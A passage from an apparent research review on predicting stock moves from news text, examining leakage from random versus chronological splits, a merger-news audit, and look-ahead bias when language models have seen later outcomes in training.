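The ratio was even more extreme on EDT, a public dataset of 106,619 corporate news articles from 2020 and 2021. A random forest scored 0.029 on random splits and 0.001 on later articles, a ratio of 28.9. The difference was only 0.028, much smaller than for most random forests in the main corpus. Xue and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of the ratio and recommend reporting the difference with confidence intervals.

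The original comparison for fine-tuned FinBERT had a separate problem, because the two splits had different sample sizes. The random split put 70% of the corpus (about 34,900 articles) in the training set and 15% (7,470 articles) in the test set. The chronological split had 21,654 training articles and 17,279 test articles. When Xue and colleagues repeated the random tests with matching sizes, the average MCC fell from 0.174 to 0.112. This reduced the ratio of the random to the chronological MCC from 2.7 to 1.75, and the difference between them from 0.110 to 0.048.

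They attribute part of the original gap to noise in a small test set, but the larger training set is a more likely reason. It gave the network more examples to learn from, and more of them came from the same days as the test articles. A smaller test set makes a score less precise but not higher on average, and five random runs gave similar results.

### The exception: mergers and acquisitions

The corpus has tags for 203 types of event, from clinical trials to management changes. Xue and colleagues picked 12 common types and tested each over eight months, and they always trained on earlier articles. Predictions from news of mergers and acquisitions had a positive MCC in seven of the eight months, with an average of 0.081.

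A coin would come up heads at least seven times out of eight with a probability of 9/256, or 3.5%. With 12 independent types of event and no skill at all, the probability that at least one does that well is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{9}{256}\right)^{12} \approx 35\%$$

The pilot was therefore weak evidence, as Xue and colleagues recognise, and they based their main claim on a further test.

The model was a logistic regression on words in the title, with 731 merger articles for training, 369 for validation and 786 for the test. The search covered 360 settings, which varied the size of the vocabulary, the use of single words or phrases, and how strongly the model could weight a word. The best setting used 100 single words and had a validation MCC of 0.228. On the test articles, which the paper describes as locked until then, it had an MCC of 0.138 and a balanced accuracy of 56.9%. The MCC was positive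 in June, July and August.

The drop from 0.228 to 0.138 is to be expected after choosing the best of 360 settings on only 369 articles. In Roth's experiments, picking the best of ten settings by their test scores inflated the AUC by 0.040 on average. The 0.138 is free of this bias if the test articles were not used to choose the setting.

On plain accuracy, the model would still have done worse than always predicting "up", which would have been right for 59.4% of the test articles. The paper gives several figures for how often the model predicted "up", from 46.6% to 59.3%. Combined with the balanced accuracy, they imply an overall accuracy between 56% and 58%. As with StockNet, the predictions carry some information but are right less often, or barely more often, than a constant prediction.

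### How the permutation test and the weekly bootstrap work

A permutation test estimates how high the MCC could be by chance alone. Xue and colleagues kept the 786 predictions fixed and shuffled the 786 labels 10,000 times, recalculating the MCC each time. Each shuffle breaks any link between text and outcome but leaves the number of rises and the number of "up" predictions unchanged, so a model cannot pass the test just by predicting the more common direction more often.

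The shuffled MCCs averaged 0.0003, with a standard deviation of 0.036. The observed MCC of 0.138 is 3.8 standard deviations above that average, and fewer than one shuffle in 1,000 gave an MCC that far from zero in either direction. Even multiplied by 12 to allow for the choice among 12 event types, that probability is below 1.2%.

Shuffling individual labels treats the articles as independent, although articles about one takeover or from one day often share a label. To allow for this, Xue and colleagues used a block bootstrap:

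1. They grouped the test articles into 11 calendar weeks.
2. They drew 11 weeks at random with replacement, so that some weeks appeared twice or more and others not at all.
3. They calculated the MCC for all the articles in the chosen weeks, using the original predictions.
4. They repeated this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results.

The resulting interval runs from 0.066 to 0.205. Its width implies a standard error of about 0.035, almost the same as in the permutation test. Results for articles from the same week therefore do not seem strongly correlated, perhaps because news of a merger mainly moves the share prices of the companies involved. However, there are only 11 weeks, and intervals from so few blocks tend to be too narrow.

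Neither calculation accounts for choices that the researchers made after seeing results. Xue and colleagues mention an earlier run with a different setting and a p-value of 0.068, above the usual 0.05 threshold. They concluded that the first search had been too narrow, and a figure in their appendix compares the original 20 settings with the later 360. If the earlier p-value came from the same 786 articles, which seems likely, they had seen one test result before they enlarged the search.

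The pilot raises a similar question, because the paper does not specify which eight months the pilot covered. The corpus also covers eight months, January to August 2025. If the pilot used those months, its results for June to August helped to single out mergers, so the later test on June to August was not independent.

### More training data, half the score

Someone forecasting in June 2025 would normally train on everything up to the end of May. When Xue and colleagues added the 369 validation articles to the training set and kept the settings fixed, the test MCC fell from 0.138 to 0.068, and the August score turned negative.

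The paper treats 0.138 as the main result and 0.068 as a check on how the model might perform in use. But the lower figure is just as free of leakage, because adding April and May to the training data gives the model no information from June. It is 1.9 permutation standard deviations above zero, and a model without skill would do at least that well about 3% of the time. That is no longer convincing once the event type has been chosen from 12.

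Other changes to the training period had less effect. Moving the training cutoff one or two weeks earlier or later gave MCCs between 0.115 and 0.156. A model trained only up to the end of February scored between 0.112 and 0.125 in each of the three test months. It scored higher in April and May (0.178 and 0.295), though its settings already suited those months. If April and May followed the same pattern as the summer, adding them to the training data should have helped, so the fall to 0.068 is hard to explain.

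In the version trained up to the end of May, the word weighted most strongly towards a rise was "december", and "november" was among those weighted towards a fall. These words relate more to when the training articles appeared than to the terms of a deal. Others, such as "sells", "majority" and "agreement", do concern deals. Removing the 40 most influential words reduced the MCC from 0.068 to 0.001.

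### No signal in US news from 2009 to 2020

Xue and colleagues used FNSPID, a public collection of US financial news, to test whether the merger result held elsewhere. They selected 37,114 headlines from December 2009 to June 2020 that contained words such as "merger" or "takeover". The training headlines ended in December 2018, and the 4,235 test headlines began in July 2019.

| Training news | Test news | MCC, title words | MCC, fine-tuned FinBERT |
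|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2009–2018 | US, 2019–2020 | −0.011 | 0.007 |
| Audit corpus | US, 2019–2020 | −0.016 | 0.000 |
| US, 2009–2018 | Audit corpus | −0.088 | 0.045 |

A small sample cannot explain the null result. With 4,235 headlines, the standard error is about 0.015, so an MCC of 0.138 would be nine standard errors above zero. When the model was trained on US news and tested on the audit's own articles, the word-count version did worse than chance and FinBERT did slightly better, so there is no consistent link in that direction either.

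The comparison is limited because the settings came from the 2025 articles and the US test period includes the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The EDT results also depended on the definition of a merger. A narrow set of keywords gave an MCC of 0.097, and a broader set that included partnerships gave 0.032. In another EDT test, training on merger headlines from 2020 and testing on those from 2021 gave an MCC of 0.008.

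Xue and colleagues conclude that the signal is specific to the mostly European deals of 2024 and 2025. It could also be due to chance, and in either case we would expect no signal in older US news. New data could distinguish the two explanations. Xue and colleagues plan to make the finished model public within a year of submission and, if they still have access to the news feed, to test it on a later quarter.

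### Leakage or a changing market?

The gap between random and chronological scores reflects both leakage and changes in the market and the news over time. A random split lets the model train on articles from the same day and about the same event as the test articles. It also lets the model learn the general conditions of summer 2025, such as which industries were rising and which words were common. A model trained only on articles up to March lacks that knowledge, so it would score lower even if no two articles covered the same event.

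Two other differences add to the gap. The chronological model was two months out of date when the test began, because April and May were validation data. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) examines such a lag as one reason models score lower after a chronological split. The test articles also differ. The random tests draw on more than five years of news, while the chronological test covers 11 weeks, which may have been harder to predict.

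The chronological score is the relevant one for a forecaster, whatever caused the gap between the two scores, because nobody can train on June's news in May. The cause does affect whether retraining would help. Retraining every week might recover part of the lost score if the market has changed, but it would not if the random-split score came from training on other reports of the same event.

A better design would use the same test articles, the same model and the same number of training articles throughout, and change only the training dates. For example, the test could consist of every third week from June to August 2025, with three training sets:

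| Training set | Includes other weeks of the summer | Includes the test weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Past only | No | No |
| Blocked | Yes | No |
| Shuffled | Yes | Yes |

The difference between "past only" and "blocked" would measure the benefit of training on articles from the surrounding period, and the difference between "blocked" and "shuffled" would measure the added benefit of training on articles from the same days and events. The blocked set would need purging around each test week, and all articles about one event would have to stay on the same side of the split, as Zhang and Zhang recommend for news and social media posts.

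Two papers already use parts of this design. *Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark for data that change over time, compares training on the past with training on all periods, using the same later test cases for both. Scores differed widely between the two on every task, and harder test cases can't explain that gap. *When Alpha Disappears* (2026) applies the same principle to financial backtests. It changes one source of leakage at a time, with the same split dates and no retuning, so that any change in the result comes from that source.

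Xue and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by repeating the EDT comparison within single quarters, where market conditions have less time to change. If change over time had caused the gap, the ratios should have shrunk. The random forest's ratio fell from 28.9 to 3.2, but logistic regression's rose from 1.7 to 15.7. Because the denominators are so close to zero, neither change is strong evidence for either explanation.

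Roth compared random and chronological splits on 129 dated datasets. Where the dates were genuine and the data changed over time, random splits raised the AUC by 0.023 on average. On 92 currency datasets used as a control, the effect was close to zero. Random splits therefore inflate the scores of some financial forecasts, those whose inputs let a model recognise the period or find a related case. News text makes both easy.

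The audit also relies on a single chronological test period for its main comparison, and scores can depend on the period chosen. Outside finance, *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) reports a score of 0.80 on one chronological split but an average of 0.88 across eight splits with different dates. Repeating the audit with walk-forward splits would show whether its test period, June to August 2025, was typical.

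Splitting by date also leaves some companies in both the training and test data. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) found a similar problem in mortgage records, where 75% of the loans appeared both before and after the cutoff and models still benefited from having seen them. Company names seem to matter little for the merger result. More than half of the 786 test articles concerned companies absent from the training data, and replacing organisation names with a placeholder lowered the MCC only from 0.138 to 0.134. Replacing capitalised words lowered it to 0.093, but this cruder method also removes words other than names.

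### Did earlier studies use random splits?

Some of the best-known studies that Xue and colleagues list used chronological splits, although Xue and colleagues write that earlier work on news and stock prices typically used random or weakly controlled ones. In *Using Structured Events to Predict Stock Price Movement*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2014) trained on news up to June 2012 and tested on news from February to November 2013. Ding and colleagues (2015) used the same dates, and the StockNet test was also chronological.

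The audit's introduction quotes accuracies of 64.2% and 58.2% from the last two studies as examples of the field's optimism. Random splits cannot explain either figure. The first was measured on a small number of test days, and the second is barely above its base rate.

The criticism fits other parts of the field better. *Predict the Future from the Past?* (2023) reports that researchers conventionally tested financial sentiment models without regard to dates, but those models predict whether a text is positive or negative, not how the share price will move. The shuffled tests on Reuters and Bloomberg headlines and on 965,375 company articles are closer examples.

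### Language models with no training on the task

Xue and colleagues also asked five language models to predict stock direction without training them on any of the articles. Two of them, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, were released in April and September 2024, so they cannot have learned what happened in June to August 2025.

The other three were commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which the researchers queried in May 2026. The paper lists their version dates, all from April or May 2026, but not their training cutoffs. Their training data could have included reports about the test months, and the audit did not check for that.

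If the models did remember the outcomes, it helped them little. The best result for general news was an MCC of 0.108, from a vote among the three commercial models. This is higher than any chronological score in the main table, but it covers only 456 articles, so its standard error is about 0.047. It was also the best of several combinations of prompts and models. On mergers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.065.

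The wording of the prompt mattered more than these differences. Qwen had an MCC of 0.115 on the 786 test articles with a prompt written for merger news, but averaged −0.022 with one meant for all types of event. It predicted "up" for 36% of the articles with the first prompt and about 77% with the second. A score from one prompt is therefore a poor guide to what such a model can do.

### Other tests across market periods

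Paired tests of this kind remain rare for financial text. The closest recent experiment is in *Quantifying Semantic Shift in Financial NLP* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which used FNSPID news about 110 large US companies to predict the size of the next day's return. It compared four periods between November 2019 and June 2022, split each one chronologically, and measured mean squared error, where lower is better.

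A fine-tuned language model had an error of 2.80 just before the pandemic and 40.95 from January to 23 March 2020. For an LSTM, an older type of neural network, the error rose only from 3.08 to 3.74. Sun and colleagues conclude that the language model is more sensitive to changes in the news. But each model was trained and tested within one period, so the experiment does not measure how well a model trained on one period predicts the next.

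The low LSTM error is also hard to believe. The split reserves the last fifth of the pandemic period for testing, and most of that falls in March 2020, when the S&P 500 moved by more than 4% on most days. On such a day, a forecast of no change has a squared error of more than 16. The paper doesn't report the error of that forecast over the test period, so readers can't tell whether either model learned anything.

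News may have predictive value despite the audit's low scores. In *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026) removed the part of the news that a company's characteristics, such as its size or recent performance, already predict. The remaining part predicted monthly returns more than twice as well as the raw news did, and it continued to predict them up to 18 months ahead.

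Xue and colleagues compare this procedure to chronological splitting because both remove something predictable. But removing the expected part of the news made returns easier to predict, while splitting by date lowered nearly every score in the audit. The two studies also measure different things, because the audit's labels cover only one trading day and treat a 0.5% rise the same as a 20% rise.

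## ChatGPT reading headlines: has the model already seen the outcome?

Three of the language models in Xue and colleagues' audit may have been trained on reports about the same months they were tested on. The best-known study of this kind, Lopez-Lira and Tang's *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023), avoided that problem by using only headlines from after the model's training cutoff. Lopez-Lira and Tang asked ChatGPT whether headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. In the latest version, from October 2025, a strategy that followed GPT-4's answers gained an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs. Its performance declined in each successive period, and costs of about 0.18% per trade would have removed the whole gain.

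Two other studies tested language models on headlines from before the models' training cutoffs, so the training data could have included the outcomes. In one, the model did better when the researchers hid the company's name. In the other, forecasts were more accurate on the days the model seemed to have memorized.

### One question per headline

Lopez-Lira and Tang prompted GPT-4 to act as a financial expert and judge whether a headline was good or bad for the named company's share price in the short term. The model answered "YES" for good news, "NO" for bad news or "UNKNOWN", and added a one-sentence explanation. They scored these answers as 1, −1 and 0.

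A December 2023 headline reported that the insurer Cigna had dropped its pursuit of its rival Humana and planned to buy back shares. A commercial sentiment tool rated this as positive for Humana. GPT-4 answered "NO" because Humana's shareholders could no longer expect a takeover premium.

Lopez-Lira and Tang used a fixed version of GPT-4 from 14 March 2023, with a stated training cutoff of September 2021. The sample runs from October 2021 to May 2024 and has 159,137 observations, each pairing a headline with one of 4,123 US companies. They removed stories that repeated recent news, as well as headlines that only reported a rise or fall in the share price, which would have revealed part of the answer.

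### A 93% hit rate that nobody could trade on

About 82% of the headlines came out overnight, between 4 p.m. and 9 a.m. For each trading day, Lopez-Lira and Tang formed a portfolio by buying the stocks with positive scores and selling short those with negative scores. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, profiting if the price falls. On average, the portfolio had 74 stocks on the buying side and 21 on the short side, with each side divided equally among its stocks.

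| Return measured | Days with a gain | Average daily return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous close to open | 625 of 670 (93.3%) | 3.06% | Not tradable |
| Open to close | 389 of 670 (58.1%) | 0.34% | 2.97 |

The first row measures the same kind of untradable jump as Halden's 4% rise at the open. It shows that GPT-4 usually interprets news the way investors do. Only the second row measures forecasts that a trader could have used.

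Both percentages are based on daily results, each averaged over nearly 100 stocks, rather than on individual predictions. Averaging cancels much of the noise in single stocks, so a small edge per headline becomes a larger one per day.

The short side earned 0.26 of the 0.34 percentage points, mostly from small companies. After bad news, the smallest third of companies fell by a further 0.70% between the open and the close, while the largest third rose by 0.06%. When Lopez-Lira and Tang weighted the stocks by company size, the Sharpe ratio dropped from 2.97 to 0.56. Prices continued to move in the predicted direction after reports of share dealings by company insiders, but not after earnings reports.

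### The effect of trading costs

News about a company rarely lasts more than a day, so the strategy replaces almost all its holdings daily. With one unit of money on each side, it trades about 1.9 units a day. Each basis point (0.01%) in the cost of buying and later selling a stock therefore reduces the daily return by about 1.9 basis points.

| Cost of buying and selling | Average daily return | Sharpe ratio |
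|---|---|---|
| None | 0.336% | 2.97 |
| 5 basis points | 0.241% | 2.13 |
| 10 basis points | 0.146% | 1.29 |
| 20 basis points | −0.045% | −0.39 |

The strategy breaks even at a trading cost of about 18 basis points. i3 Invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage* reports that it worked even with costs of 25 basis points, but the latest results no longer support this. Small companies provide most of the profit and are usually the most expensive to trade. The version weighted by company size loses money at a cost of only 5 basis points.

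### Results by year

The Sharpe ratio before costs fell from one period to the next:

| Period | Trading days | Sharpe ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 64 | 6.54 | 2.7 to 10.4 |
| 2022 | 251 | 3.68 | 1.7 to 5.6 |
| 2023 | 250 | 2.33 | 0.4 to 4.3 |
| January to May 2024 | 105 | 1.22 | −1.8 to 4.3 |

The intervals use 1/√(number of years) as the approximate standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio. This assumes that daily returns are independent. The 2024 interval is compatible both with no skill and with the same performance as in 2022.

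Costs matter more when the return before costs is lower. If volatility in 2024 was similar to the whole sample's, a cost of 5 basis points would have cut that year's Sharpe ratio to about 0.4, and 10 basis points would have made it negative.

### Why a chronological split is not enough

A chronological split separates the classifier's training and test examples, but it doesn't control what text the language model was trained on. For example, a researcher might train a classifier on GPT-4's scores for headlines from 2015 to 2018 and test it on scores for headlines from 2019. But GPT-4 was trained on text up to September 2021, including reports on how shares moved in 2019. Its scores could therefore contain information from after the forecast date, in both the training and test periods.

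Moving the split between training and test data doesn't help, because the test dates would still fall before the model's cutoff. Lopez-Lira and Tang used GPT-4 without training it on labelled examples, so they had nothing to split. They guarded against look-ahead bias by starting their sample after September 2021.

*ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) argues that look-ahead bias is a limited concern for GPT-3.5 because the model learns the general meaning of language, which is fairly stable, and is not fine-tuned on future market returns. That may be true for most headlines, but models also learn from news articles that describe large price moves.

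Kodak is an extreme example. On 28 July 2020 the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose about 318% the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date of the rise. The model assigned "up" a probability of about 99.99%.

### What happened when researchers hid the names

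Hiding the company's identity is one way to limit such recall. Glasserman and Lin tried this in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*. They used the same prompt as Lopez-Lira and Tang, but with GPT-3.5, and ran every headline twice, the second time replacing the company's name and its best-known products with "Blahblahblah".

Glasserman and Lin distinguish two ways in which a model's training data about a company can affect its answer. Suppose the headline is "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow", which is neither good nor bad news. If the training data included the poor earnings, the model may answer "bad". This is look-ahead bias, and it should raise the profits in a backtest. If the data showed only that Google generally did well in 2019, the model may answer "good". They call this distraction, and it can raise or lower profits.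 Unlike look-ahead bias, distraction can also occur with headlines published after the training cutoff.

The difference between the two runs combines both effects:

$$\text{return with names} - \text{return without names} = \text{look-ahead bias} + \text{distraction}$$

The test used one collection of 129,431 headlines gathered from the web about companies of all sizes and another of 181,908 Thomson Reuters headlines about S&P 500 companies. Returns are in basis points a day, before costs.

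| Headlines | Period | With names | Without names | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | January 2015 to September 2021 (before cutoff) | 25.08 | 30.97 | −5.89 | 0.066 |
| Web | October 2021 to December 2022 (after cutoff) | 16.32 | 11.09 | +5.23 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | January 2015 to September 2021 (before cutoff) | 10.74 | 13.84 | −3.10 | 0.017 |
| Thomson Reuters | October 2021 to December 2022 (after cutoff) | 6.07 | 12.23 | −6.16 | 0.064 |

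The text of the paper gives the third difference as 4.37, but that is the gap between the two standard deviations.

Hiding the names raised returns before the cutoff in both collections. It would have lowered them if look-ahead bias had been the main effect. Glasserman and Lin reason that look-ahead bias can only help returns, so distraction must have hurt them by more than look-ahead bias helped.

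Information about events after the forecast period can hurt a short-term forecast. Glasserman and Lin give the example of Pfizer's $160 billion bid for Allergan, which GPT-3.5 called bad news for Allergan when the name was visible but good news when it was hidden. Allergan's shares rose 6% in the next trading period, but the deal collapsed six months later. Glasserman and Lin suggest that GPT-3.5's training data may have included the collapse and influenced its answer when the name was visible.

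The test measures only the sum of the two effects, so the results don't show that look-ahead bias was small. A gain of 20 basis points from look-ahead bias and a loss of 26 from distraction would give about the same difference as a gain of 1 and a loss of 7.

If distraction were equally strong before and after the cutoff, subtracting the later difference from the earlier one would isolate look-ahead bias. This gives +3.06 basis points for Thomson Reuters and −11.12 for the web headlines. A negative value is impossible if look-ahead bias can only help, so either distraction changed between the periods or the differences are too noisy for this calculation.

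Glasserman and Lin also suggest that GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it knew the company's name. Among the web headlines before the cutoff, the strategy with names lost 242 basis points on average when its call was wrong and the anonymised call was neutral. In the reverse case, the anonymised strategy lost 97. But this evidence is weak, because another part of the same breakdown can't be right. When the named call is correct and the anonymised call is wrong, one strategy's gain must equal the other's loss, yet the published figures are a gain of 278 and a loss of 4.

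The breakdown also lets us calculate GPT-3.5's accuracy on individual headlines. With names visible and neutral answers excluded, it was right on 52.4% of the web headlines before the cutoff and 51.2% after it. For Thomson Reuters headlines, the figures are 51.3% and 53.8%. If GPT-3.5 had memorized the outcomes, that did little to improve its accuracy.

### Asking the model what it remembers

Gao and colleagues tried to measure a model's memory directly. The first draft of their paper, from December 2025, estimated how familiar the model was with the prompt. In the June 2026 revision, they ask a separate question without the headline: did this company's share price go up or down on this date? Llama-3.3-70B can answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Its familiarity with the outcome is

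$$M = P(\text{up}) + P(\text{down})$$

where the probabilities are those the model assigns to each answer. An *M* near 1 means that the model commits to a direction, and an *M* near 0 means that it answers "unknown". *M* does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

In a second prompt, the model reads a headline and forecasts whether the news is good (1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. The researchers then relate the next day's return, *r*, to this forecast, *F*, the familiarity and the product of the two:

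$$r = a + \varphi F + \eta M + \delta (F \times M) + \text{error}$$

The term *a* removes average differences between companies and between dates. If the model forecasts equally well whether or not it has memorized the day, δ should be zero. A positive δ means the forecast is more strongly related to returns on days the model has memorized, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a sign of contamination.

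The main sample contains 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023, all within the model's training period. The comparison sample has 7,568 headlines from 2024, after the model's stated cutoff of December 2023.

| | 2012–2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average familiarity, *M* | 0.414 | 0.000007 |
| Return per step in the forecast, without *M* in the equation | 0.209 points | 0.436 points |
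| t-statistic of δ | 3.64 | 1.06 |

The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance. For 2012 to 2023, φ was 0.141 and δ was 0.162. When familiarity was 0 (no recall of the day), a good forecast went with a return 0.141 percentage points higher than a neutral one. When familiarity was 1 (certain recall), the difference was 0.141 + 0.162 = 0.303 points. At the average familiarity of 0.414, the product term accounts for about a third of the forecast's total effect.

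There is also more direct evidence of memory. When the model was asked the question without a headline, the difference *P*(up) − *P*(down) predicted returns by itself, with a t-statistic of 3.53. It did so only in the half of the sample with higher familiarity. The model had no news to interpret, so the predictive power likely came from its training data.

The model can recall some outcomes, but this doesn't prove that it uses them when it forecasts from headlines. A positive δ could also arise if the model recalls days with heavy news coverage better and prices respond more to news on those days. Average familiarity was highest in 2020, at about 0.88, when the pandemic made markets volatile. The date term removes each day's average return but doesn't account for a stronger response to news. Adding the product of the forecast and market volatility to the equation would help separate the two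 explanations, but the main regressions don't include this term.

The loss of statistical significance in 2024 is weaker evidence than it appears. Gao and colleagues treat it as confirmation that the extra effect came from memory, but the 2024 sample is only about one twelfth as large as the earlier one, so standard errors should be about 3.5 times as large. Even if a typical change in familiarity mattered as much in 2024 as before, the expected t-statistic would be only 3.64 / 3.5, or about 1.0, close to the actual value of 1.06. Familiarity was also so close to zero in 2024 that there was almost no variation to test.

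Two differences between the studies could explain why only one found signs of useful memory. Llama-3.3-70B is newer than GPT-3.5. The example headline prompt for Llama also includes the date, which makes it easier for the model to recall what happened that day, whereas the prompt in Glasserman and Lin's study gives only the company and the headline.

### Why performance might fall after a cutoff

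When a model does worse after its training cutoff, lost memory is one possible reason. The signal may also weaken because more people trade on it, the market may have changed, or a short sample may mislead by chance. These explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Lost memory | Each model gets worse at its own cutoff | Two models with different cutoffs on the same headlines |
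| Wider use | All models get worse as use spreads, and prices react more fully at the open | The jump at the open against the later move, by company size |
| Different market | All models and older methods get worse at the same time | Word counts on the same headlines |
| Chance | No consistent pattern | More dates and independent sets of news |

Comparing a single model before and after its cutoff cannot separate these explanations, because the market and the number of users change at the same time. A better test compares two models with different cutoffs. For instance, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B could score the same headlines from 2022 to 2024. Llama's training data could include outcomes from the first two years, but neither model's should include outcomes from 2024. If Llama's results fell relative to GPT-4's in 2024, the likely reason would be that Llama had no memorized outcomes for that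 year, since the market was the same for both models. Models built with dated cutoffs allow this comparison at many dates. Tests of trading agents before and after a cutoff need a similar control.

Every date in Lopez-Lira and Tang's sample is after the model's stated cutoff, so the Sharpe ratio should not have fallen because the model remembered fewer of the outcomes. They favour wider use of generative AI as the explanation, but note that changing market conditions could also have contributed. Lopez-Lira told i3 Invest that the basic strategy had probably already stopped working. Wider use only partly fits the timing, because more than half of the fall came between late 2021 and 2022, when the ratio dropped from 6.54 to 3.68, and ChatGPT was not available until November 2022. Some professional investors may have started using generative AI earlier, since Lopez-Lira and Tang cite research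 that found a sharp rise in its use by asset managers in 2022.

Chance is hard to rule out, because the four results would differ by at least this much roughly 15% of the time if the true Sharpe ratio had been about 3 throughout. The steady downward trend more strongly suggests that the decline is real, though it does not identify the cause. A straight line fitted to the four values falls by about 1.8 a year, a little over two standard errors from zero.

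In the Llama results, the forecast's link with returns was about twice as strong in 2024, after the cutoff, as in 2012 to 2023. This complicates both the memory and the wider-use explanations, because lost memory and wider use of language models by traders would each have weakened the link. Gao and colleagues used different news and measured returns over a different window, so their result does not contradict the decline in the GPT-4 strategy, but it does show that forecasts don't always get worse after a cutoff.

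### Limits of testing after the cutoff

The simplest protection is to test only on headlines published after the model's training cutoff, but this requires knowing the cutoff. Lopez-Lira and Tang's appendix gives June 2021 for GPT-3.5, while Glasserman and Lin give September 2021. The disagreement doesn't affect either study, because both start their clean samples in October 2021, but it would affect a test that began in July.

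Lopez-Lira and Tang also acknowledge that GPT-4 may have learned from later text during fine-tuning, so they compared its scores with GPT-3.5's. GPT-4's advantage in predicting the later price move was −0.4 basis points per headline in 2021, 8.9 in 2023 and 3.7 in 2024. They argue that an advantage based on memory would have shrunk as the information aged. However, remembering an outcome helps mainly on the date of that outcome, so GPT-4's advantage could have risen in 2022 and early 2023 if it had seen some text from that period.

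The model's release date is a safer limit, because a version frozen on 14 March 2023 cannot have learned about anything that happened later. The 2024 results are therefore free of such leakage, and so are those from most of 2023. Separate results for the dates before and after 14 March would be a useful check, but the paper reports only 2023 as a whole.

This protection disappears if a provider updates the model under the same name. Providers also withdraw old models, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT 3.5, and others can then no longer repeat a test. Gao and colleagues chose Llama-3.3-70B partly because anyone can download and keep the same version.

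Anonymising text allows the use of older dates, but it often leaves clues. Glasserman and Lin removed product names because a model would recognise Apple from a headline about a new iPhone. In a headline about Microsoft's Xbox, however, they replaced both names but left the title of the game *Halo Infinite*. In another, they hid the chipmaker Xilinx but left AMD's name and the news that the two companies were in merger talks. Their program also found nothing to replace in 22% of the web headlines. Removing every clue would make recall harder but would also remove information a forecaster could legitimately use, such as the company's size or industry.

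Waiting for enough new data takes a long time. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years of results before its expected measured Sharpe ratio is two standard errors above zero, because the standard error is 1/√(number of years). A new model with a later cutoff has almost no clean data at first, but older models have more. By December 2026, Llama-3.3-70B had nearly three years of headlines from after its cutoff available for testing, compared with the one year that Gao and colleagues used.

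## Language models trained only on text from before the forecast

Several teams have built models with early training cutoffs instead of waiting for headlines from after a new model's cutoff. They train a series of models, each on text up to a given year, and use each one to forecast only later returns. For example, a model trained on text through 2014 forecasts returns in 2015. This gives a backtest of ten years or more in which no model has seen text from after the forecast date.

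Researchers can also use the series to measure look-ahead bias, by giving the same headlines to a model whose training ran past the forecast dates and comparing the two sets of forecasts. So far, one team has found little bias in forecasts from news, while another has found a statistically strong effect. A third study tested models that take past returns as input instead of text, and found that training on later data usually made forecasts worse.

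### ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT: a small gap

In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built two models for each year from 1999 to 2024. ChronoBERT converts text into numerical summaries, while ChronoGPT is a text generator from which they extracted similar summaries.

They tested both on Dow Jones newswire headlines from January 2008 to July 2023. For each company, they combined the headlines from one 4 p.m. close to the next and measured the return over the following trading day, from close to close. The Halden headline from Tuesday evening would count as Wednesday's news, and its return would run from Wednesday's close to Thursday's, which excludes the jump at Wednesday's open.

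A regression fitted to data from earlier months predicted each stock's return from the summaries. Each day, the strategy bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest. Its Sharpe ratio was 4.80 with ChronoBERT, 4.48 with ChronoGPT and 4.90 with Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data extend beyond the end of the test period. He and colleagues conclude that look-ahead bias is modest in this task.

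The gap of 0.10 between ChronoBERT and Llama is small compared with the standard error of each ratio, about 0.25. Llama's larger size should account for part of the gap. That leaves even less for memory of later events to explain, unless later knowledge also interfered with Llama's forecasts, as may have happened with GPT-3.5.

However, this test limits how much memorization can help. Llama supplies only a summary, and a regression with the same weights for every company turns it into a forecast. If Llama has memorized that one stock jumped on one day, this helps only if it shifts the summary in a direction that the regression associates with high returns in general.

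Memorisation can affect the results more when the model is asked for a judgement directly. In a follow-up paper, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained ChronoGPT to follow instructions and asked it whether each headline was favourable for the share price. The strategy bought stocks with favourable news and shorted those with unfavourable news from January 2007 to July 2023.

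| Model | Training runs past the forecast date | Annual return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | No | 8.2% | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Yes | 2.6% | 0.38 |
| Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat | Yes | 12.2% | 1.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Yes | 14.6% | 1.76 |

He et al. divide 0.95 by 1.76 and infer that at least 54% of the predictability remains without leakage. They say "at least" because the other models had more training text (about 31 times as much for Qwen), which probably explains part of the gap. But the figure depends on the comparison model, and the same division against Llama-3.2-1B gives 250%. Sampling error alone makes the 54% uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

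Comparisons within the ChronoGPT series are more informative because the models share a design. If memory of later events had helped much, the 2024 model should have had the highest Sharpe ratio in every earlier period, but it did not. The models matched to the forecast date did better than the series average. He and colleagues suggest that a model does best with the vocabulary of its own time, since expressions such as "meme stocks" have meanings specific to a period.

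### DatedGPT: a strong test result and a smaller gain

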